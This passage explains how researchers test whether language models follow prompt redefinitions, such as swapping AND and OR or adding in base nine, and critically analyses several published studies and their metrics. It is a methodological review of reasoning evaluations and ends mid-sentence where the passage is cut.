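# Redefining Logical Connectives and Terms to Test Whether Language Models Follow Stated Rules

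## How a redefinition test works

A redefinition test checks whether a language model follows a rule in its prompt when that rule contradicts the usual meaning of a word or symbol. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. The prompt includes a redefinition, which is an explicit statement that a familiar word or symbol, such as AND or π, has a different meaning for this task. The tester then asks a question whose answer depends on the new meaning.

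Many of these tests use connectives, which are words or symbols such as AND, OR and IF-THEN that join statements and fix the truth of the whole from the truth of the parts. A simple prompt might read:

> In this task, AND means what OR usually means, and OR means what AND usually means. The door is locked. The window is not locked. True or false: "The door is locked AND the window is locked"?

A model that follows the redefinition answers "true", because the statement now needs only one true part and the door is locked. A model that keeps the ordinary meaning of AND answers "false". This is anchoring, which means giving the answer that was right under the old meaning after the prompt has replaced that meaning. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) calls the same behaviour "semantic override". The adaptation rate is the share of test items on which the output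 follows the redefinition. *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the swap of AND and OR and called its version of this figure the modification rate.

Redefinitions also appear in ordinary technical work. Thota and colleagues point out that an exam question may redefine an operator for that question alone, and that hardware documentation may describe a logic gate (a circuit element that computes a connective) with nonstandard behaviour. People solving such problems are supposed to give the local definition priority over the usual one.

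### Default meanings and the prompt

A language model learns how words are used from its training text rather than from definitions supplied beforehand. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. In the training text, people mostly write "and" between two things they hold to be true together, and logic textbooks repeatedly print the same four-row table for AND. Predicting such text well requires treating AND in the usual way. The meaning a word or symbol usually has in the training text is its default meaning.

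*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) distinguishes the information stored in a model's weights during training from the information it processes only when it runs, including the prompt. The paper notes that a prompt can bring the two into conflict by contradicting the training text. A redefinition does this. It doesn't change the weights, so the old meaning is still present while the model computes its answer, and the redefinition has to outweigh it.

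*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) gives some idea of how far one instruction can shift a model's default use of everyday words. The researchers formed all 870 ordered pairs from 30 English words and told Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret the first word of each pair as if it were the second. In their example, the model has to read "letter" as "mouse" and then continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

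But when Goworek and Dubossarsky put one ordinary sentence about a mouse between the instruction and the question, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect when no instruction came before it. An ordinary sentence about a letter weakened the redefinition without reversing it. Anyone writing a redefinition test therefore needs to check the rest of the prompt for sentences that use the words in their old sense.

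It is also unclear whether the 59% measures how well the model followed the instruction. The instruction was about how to read a word, but the 59% is based on which word the model wrote. Someone could read "letter" as "mouse" throughout and still sensibly write "mouse" when the sentence calls for that word. A true-or-false question about a connective mostly avoids this problem, since the answer depends on how the model reads the connective.

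### Truth tables and quantifiers

Classical logic treats every statement as either true or false, so the meaning of a connective is a table that gives the truth value of the whole statement for each combination of truth values in its parts. Two statements have four combinations, and each further statement doubles the number, so n statements have 2^n. NOT is slightly unusual among connectives because it applies to a single statement, whose truth value it reverses.

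| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | IF A THEN B | NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

The OR in the table is inclusive, so it is also true when both parts are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* contrasts this with the "or" of a parent who tells a child they can buy the toy robot or the toy truck, meaning only one of them. IF-THEN is false only on the row where the first part is true and the second is false. Any IF-THEN statement with a false first part is therefore true, including "If Paris is in Spain, then snow is black."

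According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English "if ... then" does not always work like this. When a test redefines OR or IF-THEN, putting the intended truth table in the prompt helps, because an unexpected answer may otherwise come from everyday English rather than the redefinition.

Quantifiers are expressions such as "all" and "some" that specify how many things a statement covers. They are closely related to AND and OR. In the informal reading given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Duality in Logic and Language*, "all things are P" amounts to "Pa AND Pb AND Pc ...", and "some things are P" amounts to "Pa OR Pb OR Pc ...", where P is a property and a, b, c and so on are the things in question.

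For example, a prompt might swap the meanings of "all" and "some" for a room with three lamps, where lamps 1 and 2 are on and lamp 3 is off. Under the usual meanings, "all the lamps are on" is false. After the swap it is true, because one lit lamp is enough. "Some lamps are on" changes from true to false, because it now requires all three lamps to be on. If all three lamps were on, both sentences would be true before and after the swap, and if all three were off, both would be false.

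### Three kinds of redefinition

Testers change meanings in three ways, and a failure means something a little different in each.

A redefinition test can give a familiar symbol a new meaning. One item from McKenzie and colleagues redefines π as 462, asks for its first digit and offers the answers 4 and 3. Thota and colleagues give the example "NAND is defined as AND". NAND is normally a gate that outputs false only when both inputs are true, so its output is always the opposite of AND's. These tasks don't require the old meaning, and a model that answers 3 to the question about π has used the old meaning instead of the new one.

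A prompt can also swap the meanings of two familiar symbols, as the one about the door and the window does. Both old meanings stay in use, each under the other's name, and a model can carry out only half of the swap. For example, "(A OR B) AND C" is false under the default meanings when A is true and B and C are false. It is also false after a full swap, which makes it "(A AND B) OR C" in ordinary terms. But a model that changes AND to OR without changing OR to AND gets "true". This item can't detect anchoring, because the default and swapped meanings give the same answer, but it is quite good at detecting a half-finished swap.

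Finally, a tester can give an unfamiliar symbol a familiar meaning, as in "⊗ means OR", another example from Thota and colleagues. The model has much less of a default meaning to set aside, so the test is useful as a control. If a model cannot apply a stated definition even to a symbol it has rarely seen, its failures on AND may come from trouble with definitions in general rather than from the old meaning of AND. However, it is hard to find a symbol with no prior meaning. Mathematicians already use ⊗ for the tensor product, an operation on vectors, so it also has some default meaning.

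### Items that discriminate

An item can provide evidence of adaptation only if it is discriminating, meaning that its correct answer differs under the old and new meanings. The question about the first digit of π is discriminating because redefining π as 462 changes the correct answer from 3 to 4. If the prompt had redefined π as 350, the correct answer would have been 3 under both meanings, so a model could have answered correctly while ignoring the redefinition.

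A redefinition test that uses AND and OR has many discriminating rows, meaning truth-table rows where the two connectives give different values. With two statements, these are the two middle rows, where one statement is true and the other false. With n statements, AND and OR agree only on the row where all the statements are true and the row where all are false. On every other row, at least one statement is true and at least one is false, so OR is true and AND is false. That leaves 2^n − 2 discriminating rows out of 2^n.

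| Statements joined | Rows | Rows on which AND and OR differ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 93.75% |

Since "all" and "some" are AND and OR over a list, the same count holds for them over n things. They never differ when the list has only one thing on it. If a model reads OR as exclusive, the AND and OR columns for two statements differ on three rows instead of two, which is another reason to print the table. Redefining NAND as AND changes the answer on all four rows, so every item can distinguish a model that uses the new definition from one that uses the usual one.

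The shares in the table assume that each row comes up equally often, which may not be true in a real set of questions. Suppose each item joins n statements, and each statement is true with probability p, independently of the others. The two rows without a difference, all true and all false, then come up with probability p^n and (1 − p)^n, so the share of discriminating items is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. If nine in ten statements are true and each item joins two of them, the share is 18%. If the problem presents every statement as true, the share is zero for any n.

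Longer formulas need checking too. The majority function of three inputs is true when at least two of them are true, and one can write it as

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C).

Swapping the connectives gives

(A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C).

This second formula is false whenever at least two of the three statements are false, so it is true whenever at least two are true. The swap changes all five connectives but leaves the answer the same on all eight rows. A test built from this formula would therefore contain no discriminating items, although it looks harder than one built from "A AND B". The formula "(A AND B) OR C" is an intermediate case, since the swap changes its answer on two of the eight rows.

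Swapping AND and OR throughout a formula that contains only AND, OR and NOT has the same effect as reversing every input and then reversing the result. This is because "A AND B" always has the same truth value as "NOT (NOT A OR NOT B)", and the same holds with AND and OR exchanged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this equivalence as the best-known example of duality in logic. If f(x) is the formula's default value on a row x, and x′ is the row with every input reversed, then the value after the swap is NOT f(x′). The swap therefore changes the value on row x exactly when f(x′) = f(x), which is quick to check.

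The tester reverses all the inputs and evaluates the formula again with the default meanings. If the value stays the same, the item discriminates. In the door and window example, reversing both inputs gives an unlocked door and a locked window. "Door AND window" is still false, so the item discriminates. Reversing the inputs of the majority function always reverses the majority, so the value changes and no majority item discriminates. The shortcut does not work for formulas with IF-THEN, because the swap does not change IF-THEN.

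### From accuracy to adaptation rate

Many tests report accuracy, the share of items with a correct answer under the new meaning. How much this reveals depends on the mix of items. Let d be the share of discriminating items and r the adaptation rate on those items, and take a model that otherwise uses the default meaning and makes no other mistakes. On the non-discriminating items, a share of 1 − d, the default meaning happens to give the right answer, so the model gets all of them right. On the discriminating items it gets a share r right. Adding the two parts gives

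accuracy = (1 − d) + d × r.

With d = 0.5 and r = 0.05, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.025, or 52.5%. On a test of 1,000 items, the model gets 500 right that it would have got right without any redefinition in the prompt, and only 25 of the other 500. A reader who sees only the 52.5% could easily conclude that the model follows the new rule about half the time, when it does so on one discriminating item in twenty.

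The same model looks better or worse as the mix changes:

| Share of discriminating items (d) | Accuracy with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 76.25% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 28.75% |
| 100% | 5% |

If a published test gives both accuracy and d, one can calculate the adaptation rate as r = (accuracy − (1 − d)) / d. This estimate is too low for a model that makes ordinary mistakes on the non-discriminating items, because the formula counts those mistakes as failures to apply the redefinition. Reporting results on the discriminating items alone is simpler and avoids the problem.

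Even then, researchers need to compare the rate with chance. A program that answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin scores about 50% on any mix of items, close to the anchored model's 52.5% above. On discriminating items alone, the coin-tossing program still scores about 50%, but the anchored model scores 5%. An adaptation rate of 50% on true-or-false items is therefore no evidence of rule-following, while a rate well below 50% points to a definite pull towards the old meaning. On open-ended questions, a wrong answer may not be a sign of anchoring, because it may be wrong under both meanings. A low rate also does not show whether the model took in the changed condition, so some experiments add a comprehension check, a simple extra question about the condition itself.

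## Swapping the definitions of AND and OR

In February 2024, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba and East China Normal University published a test in which the prompt swaps the definitions of AND and OR. They wanted to find out whether language models apply logical rules or rely on learned associations between words. The models hardly ever changed their use of the two words to fit the new definitions. The researchers concluded that language models "do not truly understand logical rules", but it is not entirely clear what the models failed at.

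### The models and the tasks

The study covered seven chat models, which are language models with extra training in answering users. Three were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), and four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 7, 14, 72 and 200 billion (7B, 14B, 72B and 200B). All seven are now several generations old, so these results from early 2024 are a poor guide to current models.

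Yan and colleagues relied on in-context examples, which are solved problems placed before the question in the prompt, and did no training of their own. Their main accuracy tests used either four or eight examples.

The problems came from an existing collection. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *LogiCoT*, describe nearly 69,000 logic exercises for which GPT-4 wrote step-by-step explanations. They built the collection to train smaller models, and Yan and colleagues used parts of it as a test. Some exercises ask for a translation from English into logical notation, and others are multiple-choice questions about a passage. Yan and colleagues illustrate the swap with exercises from EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with proofs that people wrote by hand. Each step of a proof has a fixed format:

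> [BECAUSE] statement [AND] statement [INFER] conclusion

The words in brackets mark the role of each part. A conclusion can then serve as a statement in the next step.

### One item before and after the swap

An EntailmentBank item that Liu and colleagues print asks why the constellation Leo appears in different areas of the sky throughout the year. It supplies 25 short statements, many of them irrelevant, such as that a circle is a kind of shape. The answer is that the Earth revolves around the Sun. In shortened form, the proof has these two steps:

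> [BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [AND] constellations contain stars [INFER] Leo contains stars.
>
> [BECAUSE] Leo contains stars [AND] the Earth's orbit makes stars seem to move over the year [INFER] the Earth's orbit makes Leo seem to move over the year.

In the swap test, the prompt begins with solved examples that use AND in the ordinary way, followed by the statement "The concepts of logical AND and logical OR have now been swapped." It then gives Wikipedia's definition of OR under the name AND, and its definition of AND under the name OR. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer a new question using the revised definitions.

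For an item like the one about Leo, the model has to work out which word now expresses the link between the two statements. The first step needs both of them. Knowing that Leo is a constellation is no help unless constellations contain stars, and knowing that constellations contain stars is no help unless Leo is one. The word for "both" used to be AND and is now OR, so the model should write:

> [BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [OR] constellations contain stars [INFER] Leo contains stars.

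If the model leaves [AND] in place, the step becomes a bad argument under the new definitions, because AND now requires only one of the statements to be true. In ordinary notation, "IF (A OR B) THEN C" is equivalent to "(IF A THEN C) AND (IF B THEN C)", so each statement would have to support the conclusion on its own, and neither does.

However, the swap does not change the answer to the science question. The Earth still revolves around the Sun, and every statement in the proof is still true, so a model could ignore the new definitions and still answer correctly. Yan and colleagues therefore had to look at the words in the proof. Their modification rate measures how often the output has OR where it would otherwise have AND, and vice versa.

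The Leo proof contains no OR, so it tests only half of the swap. Other exercises in the collection use OR but have other problems. One translation exercise that Liu and colleagues print has the premises "Tom is a wild turkey" and, in logical notation, "NOT (Tom is a wild turkey AND Tom is an Eastern wild turkey)". Reading this AND as OR turns the second premise into the claim that Tom is neither a wild turkey nor an Eastern wild turkey. That contradicts the other premise, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. A tester who applies a swap to ready-made exercises therefore has to check each one.

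### How often the models adapted

The modification rate was below 1% for the smaller models (7B and 13B) and below 5% for the larger ones. Yan and colleagues then tried two remedies, but only one brought a large improvement.

| What the prompt contained | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged definitions | below 1% | below 5% |
| Also an instruction to interchange the words | no figure | some improvement, no figure |
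| Also a worked rewriting | no figure | roughly 40–50% |

Yan and colleagues instructed the model to swap AND and OR while keeping the text grammatical and logically consistent. They report a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than they expected. The request for logical consistency may have interfered. A model that still reads the words in their ordinary senses can't satisfy it, since changing AND to OR makes the Leo proof invalid in those senses.

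For the other remedy, the researchers added an example of the change they wanted, with placeholders instead of real sentences. The example began with a line in the usual format, containing "Statement1 [AND] Statement2", followed by the same line with [OR] under the heading "Your Modification". The prompt then told the model that it was its turn.

This raised the rate for what the researchers call "the large-scale model", which they don't identify. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the published text reads "to over 40 50%". The PDF and a web version of the paper both have this wording, so the error is probably in the original text. Most likely a dash or tilde is missing between the two numbers, which would make the result 40–50%.

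The rates are also hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues do not state how many items they used or give a table of modification rates by model and task. Without the number of items, readers cannot tell whether the larger models really did better than the smaller ones. If two models answered 100 items each, and one adapted on none and the other on four, the results would fit the published limits. But a gap of that size would appear about 12% of the time even if the models were equally good. With 1,000 items each, 9 adaptations against 49 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

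It is also unclear whether the rate counts single connectives or whole proofs. The Leo proof has two connectives. If a model changes each one independently with 70% probability, its rate is 70% by connectives but only 49% by whole proofs. This difference matters a good deal for the 40–50% rate, but hardly matters for the rate below 5%, which is very low on either count.

### Changing the connectives in the examples

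In another experiment, Yan and colleagues left the definitions unchanged and swapped AND and OR in the in-context examples. The models then swapped them in their outputs too. The researchers do not report how often this happened, but their description suggests that it was routine. So the models could readily produce the unusual wording when the examples contained it, but they rarely did so when given only a definition.

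The researchers also replaced the markers with unrelated words such as APPLE and BANANA. They report that this did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, which here means accuracy on the original tasks and has nothing to do with the modification rate. Their figures for EntailmentBank with four examples are as follows:

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with replaced markers |
|---|---|---|---|
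| LLaMA 2 7B | 46.2% | 56.4% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72.2% | 76.7% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 74.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 53.5% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 72.1% | 78.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 76.4% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 200B | 80.9% | 92.8% | 93.4% |

Replacing the markers made practically no difference for the three largest models, but the four smaller ones lost between 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points. LLaMA 2 13B lost the whole 4.5-point gain in accuracy that the examples had given it. On the translation exercises, it fell from 72.4% to 63.7%, below its 68.2% with no examples. The claim that the markers hardly matter therefore holds only for the large models. The table also has a single column for all replaced markers, so the effect of APPLE can't be separated from the effect of exchanging AND and OR.

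Yan and colleagues infer that the models mainly use the fact that some marker has to link the two statements, and make little use of its logical meaning. This is plausible, but another of their results weakens the inference. They filled the example proofs with random sentences from Wikipedia, so that the steps made no sense whatever the markers were. Qwen 200B still scored 90.0%, against 92.8% with ordinary examples and 80.9% with none. The large models apparently got little from the content of the example proofs and used them mostly as a guide to the format of an answer. Since making the whole proof nonsense lowered the score by less than three points, it is no surprise that one odd word in it has no effect.

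The result with APPLE also has a more charitable explanation. Someone who reads four proofs of the form "because X APPLE Y, infer Z" will probably conclude that APPLE means "and" and solve the next problem easily. The model may likewise have learned from the examples that APPLE is a new name for a familiar connective, in which case its steady accuracy is a success.

### A new meaning or a new label

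The worked rewriting raised the modification rate about tenfold, but it may not have taught the models anything about the new definitions. It shows the same line once with AND and once with OR. A program that swapped every AND and OR in a text would score 100% on this task without representing what either word means. The placeholders add to the problem because "Statement1" and "Statement2" are neither true nor false, so the line has no truth value whichever word joins them.

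Replacing labels can be part of a good method. A person working with the swapped definitions might well write OR wherever they would normally write AND, and keep in mind that OR now means "both". Yan and colleagues' score covers only the label, so it can't distinguish this person from the find-and-replace program. That would require checking whether the new meaning affects anything else the person writes.

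If the model wrote "[BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [OR] constellations contain stars [INFER] Leo contains stars", it would also have helped to ask whether, according to this line, either statement alone would be enough for the conclusion. Under the new definitions the answer is no, because OR requires both. A model that has only changed the label, and still reads OR in the ordinary way, would answer yes.

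The researchers describe no comparison prompt that gave the worked rewriting with the ordinary definitions, or with no definitions at all. Such a prompt would also have been useful, because if the rate had still been 40–50%, the swapped definitions would have contributed nothing to it.

The rate with the worked rewriting is also surprisingly low. The prompt specified which words to exchange and included the result, so the task no longer required logic, yet the model still failed on about half of the items. Some of these failures must have had causes other than a lack of logical understanding, such as a strong tendency to keep to the format of the earlier examples. The same causes presumably contributed to the rate of below 5% in the original test. Some of the failures that Yan and colleagues treat as a sign of missing logical understanding would therefore probably occur even in a task that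 had nothing to do with logic.

### Does the low rate show a lack of understanding?

Yan and colleagues argue that a model that understands the symbols and their rules should swap AND and OR accurately, while one that relies mainly on associations between words should rarely manage it. The models rarely did, and the researchers conclude that the models lack comprehension.

The weak point is the claim about what a model with comprehension would do. A low rate favours their conclusion only if such a model would have scored much higher, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that it would.

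The prompt gives conflicting guidance. Its examples use AND in the ordinary sense, and if four examples had two steps each, as in the Leo proof, the model would see eight ordinary uses of [AND] before the new definitions. The word "now" in the announcement suggests that the examples predate the change, so a careful reader could reconcile them with the new definitions. But the examples are also the model's only guide to the format of a proof, and they use [AND] as the marker. A reader could therefore reasonably decide that the redefinition applies to the logical concept and that the marker should stay as it is. Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment with "letter" and "mouse" shows how much one ordinary sentence can weaken a redefinition, although in their prompts the sentence came after the instruction.

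Yan and colleagues quote an output from Qwen 200B that explicitly addresses this conflict. It contains an apology for a misunderstanding and a statement that the examples do not fit the new definitions, followed by a correct description of the modified OR as one in which "both conditions must be true for the conclusion to hold". Yan and colleagues present the output as a sign of "underlying confusions or rationales", but it is better evidence that the model had taken in the change than that it had not. A single quoted output can't show how often this happened. A comprehension check, such as researchers have used for arithmetic in unusual number bases, could have settled the matter.

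The other reason for doubt is that the score counts changed words, and the researchers do not report whether the resulting inferences were valid under the new definitions. The find-and-replace program would get a perfect score, while a model that explained the new meaning of OR correctly and drew the right conclusion would fail if it still wrote [AND].

The pattern experiment makes this problem more serious. If Yan and colleagues are right that the models treat [AND] as an all-purpose link between statements, then the marker isn't functioning as the logical connective. When a model leaves it unchanged after logical AND is redefined, we learn how the model handles markers, but little about whether it can reason with AND. The researchers draw the same conclusion from both experiments, but stronger support for their view of the marker in the pattern experiment makes the swap test weaker evidence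 about logic.

The study also has no baseline for AND and OR in their ordinary meanings on questions where the choice between them matters. Small models make mistakes even with the ordinary meanings. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) describes errors by LLaMA 3.1 8B, a later model than those in the swap test, on everyday questions whose answer options join two statements. Asked about combustibility, the model chose "ignites rapidly AND melts into liquid". Only the first half is right, so the AND statement is wrong. If a model already overlooks half of an ordinary AND statement, its failure under a swap may have little to do with the swap.

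Yan and colleagues deny in their abstract that language models truly understand logical rules, but when they discuss the results they credit the larger models with "a rudimentary understanding of these logical predicates". The milder statement fits the evidence better. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that in early 2024 these models took the wording of their proofs from the examples in the prompt, and that a definition calling for different wording had almost no effect on it. This is still discouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour with a definition alone.

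### Newer models and quantifiers

A short literature search found no direct replication of the AND and OR swap on newer models, although it could easily have missed one. Thota and colleagues have tested redefined logic gates on models from 2026, but with different kinds of questions. The rates below 1% and 5% therefore describe only LLaMA 2 and early Qwen models.

There also seems to be no published test that swaps the quantifiers "all" and "some", though the search for one was even more limited, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Such a test would be easy to build and could reuse the kind of lists used in *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023), which tested "every" in its ordinary meaning. The researchers listed objects with their colours and asked whether "Everything is blue" was true. BERT-large, a small language model from before the chatbot era, could not reliably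 get this right with two objects, and the similar RoBERTa-large failed with five.

Two studies from 2026 come fairly close. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a stated reading of the word "not". Their problems consist of rules in which "not" means that something cannot be proved. For example, one rule might make e true if f is not true, and another might make f true if e is not true. These rules have two consistent solutions, one where e is true and f is false, and one where the reverse holds. So e counts as true if a statement only has to hold in some solution, but not if it has to hold in every solution. The prompt specifies which standard to use.

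| Model | "In some solution" | "In every solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% |

Scores of about two-thirds overstate how well the last three models follow the instruction, because the correct answer is yes for 90 of the test's 120 sets of rules under each of the two standards. A program that always answers yes would score 75% in both columns, more than any of these three models.

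The problem is clearest in sets of rules that contradict themselves and so have no consistent solution. For these sets, the claim that a statement holds in some solution is false, but the claim that it holds in every solution is vacuously true, because there is no solution in which it fails. On 30 such sets, two of the three weaker models got 23 and 25 right under the "every" standard but 3 and 2 right under the "some" standard. They were apparently answering yes without noticing the contradiction, and yes is correct only under the "every" standard.

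The perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much stronger evidence. When Bao and colleagues left the standard unstated, both models used a default reading that matched none of the readings in the test, so they had to override that default to follow a stated standard. But "some" and "every" kept their ordinary meanings throughout. The models had to apply the quantifier that the prompt specified, which is easier than treating "every" as if it meant "some".

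Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, changed what "every object" covers. Their problems involve a current situation and other situations reachable from it. One problem states that every object that exists now has a certain status in every reachable situation, and asks whether every object existing in those situations must also have that status there. The conclusion follows if the prompt rules out new objects, but not if new objects can appear, because a new one might lack the status. The researchers gave each problem to the models twice, changing only this rule, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so a model that ignores the rule and gives the same answer twice scores zero.

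On the 80 pairs of this kind, five models that had to answer immediately scored between 5% and 73.8%. Independent coin tosses would score 25%. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 7.5% to 85% on the same prompts when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode, which lets it write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Yan and colleagues' models also wrote out steps, but in a fixed proof format that left little room for working out what the swap required. A replication on newer models would need to test them with and without a chain of thought. It could also use the paired scoring to show whether an answer changes when the definition does.

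## Arithmetic in base nine and a check that the change was understood

Swapping AND and OR left it unclear whether the models had understood the new definitions. In an earlier study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave language models familiar tasks with one condition changed, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. They also asked a simple question about the changed condition to check whether the models understood it. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, usually got the simple question right and the sums wrong.

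### A procedure and its conditions

Wu and colleagues describe a task as applying a procedure f to a question x under a set of conditions w, and they write the answer as f_w(x). For the sum 27 + 62, the procedure is to add column by column and carry when a column's total is too large for one digit. One condition is that the numbers are in base ten, which people rarely state because it nearly always holds.

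A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well when the prompt changes the base, but one that has learned habits specific to base ten should do worse. The researchers made this comparison on 11 tasks. Some of the changes redefine symbols. For example, "27" in base nine stands for the number usually written as 25. Other changes, such as turning a drawing upside down, don't alter the meaning of any symbol.

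The study tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt asked for a chain of thought ("Let's think step by step"), except for program writing, which the researchers tested only without that request.

| Task | Default condition | Changed condition | Default accuracy | Changed accuracy |
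|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base ten | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a program's output | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing a program | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0% | 66–70% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8% | 82.7% |
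| Locating objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | 98.0% | 9–71% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Flipped or rotated | 86.0% | 47–52% |
| Placing fingers for guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10–26% |
| Naming a note in a melody | C major | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
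| Completing a set in the card game SET | Usual rule | Different rule for numbers | 100% | 61.0% |

Accuracy fell on every task, but the drops don't all mean the same thing. Each chess opening was legal from exactly one of the two starting positions, so a model that kept using the usual position would have got nearly all of the changed items wrong. GPT-4 got 53.6% of them right, close to chance, so it may have been guessing or using the new position about half the time.

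### Adding with a different carry

Base nine has the digits 0 to 8, and its columns are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. Wu and colleagues illustrate the change with 27 + 62:

| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right column | 7 + 2 makes nine: write 9 | 7 + 2 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Left column | 2 + 6 makes eight: write 8 | 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 |
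| Answer | 89 | 100 |

One can check the result by converting to base ten. In base nine, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base nine because it is one 81, no nines and no ones. The two calculations differ only in when to carry.

The researchers drew 1,000 two-digit sums for each base. For the unusual bases, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that adds in base ten gets every item wrong.

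| Model | Chain of thought | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 8.3% | 6.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 12.6% | 9.8% | 99.0% | 2.7% | 17.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | no | 22.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 6.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | yes | 1.4% | 0.9% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
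| PaLM-2 | no | 6.4% | 2.2% | 98.7% | 3.4% | 23.4% |
| PaLM-2 | yes | 1.1% | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Chain of thought did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 11 to 18 points in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8, and it made Claude and PaLM-2 much worse in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised some answers without learning how to derive them, so that writing out the steps introduces mistakes.

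In-context examples helped GPT-4 far more. Each one stated the base and worked through a sum column by column, including the carry.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

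A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as extra digits. Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples are unlikely to close the gap because the gains level off as the number of examples approaches 16. That seems fair for base nine, where going from 8 to 16 examples added only 2.6 points. It is less convincing for base 11, where the same increase added 7.3 points, and for base 8, where the gap had already closed.

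These examples are also better evidence than the worked rewriting in the AND and OR study, because a model can't get a new base-nine sum right by copying words from an old one.

A model that sees only finished sums can learn something much cruder than the rule. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Google's small model Gemma-2 9B 32 solved base-eight sums without stating the rule or showing any working. They then sorted new sums by how the base-eight answer differs from the base-ten one. The answer to 60 + 16 is 76 in both bases. For 25 + 16, only the last digit changes, from 41 in base ten to 43 in base eight. For 13 + 35, both digits change, from 48 to 50.

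When the base-ten answer needed changing for base nine, the model failed to change it correctly about five times in six. It also changed a digit in 7% of the cases where no change was needed. Ye and colleagues infer that the model adds in base ten and sometimes applies a correction, but doesn't reliably identify when one is needed. A test with many sums like 60 + 16, which equals 76 in both bases, would have hidden this.

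### The comprehension check

A model could fail at base-nine arithmetic because it ignored the sentence about the base. To test for this, Wu and colleagues separately asked which number comes after a given one under the same condition. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten and 20 in base nine. If a model answers 20 but still gets the sums wrong, it has presumably read the condition but failed to apply it while adding.

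GPT-4 answered 90% of the base-nine questions correctly, compared with 38.6% of the sums. However, the 90% is a little flattering. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 0, and after 20 comes 21 in either base, so a model that counted in base ten throughout would have scored 50%. If each model got this easy half entirely right, its score on the other half follows from the total:

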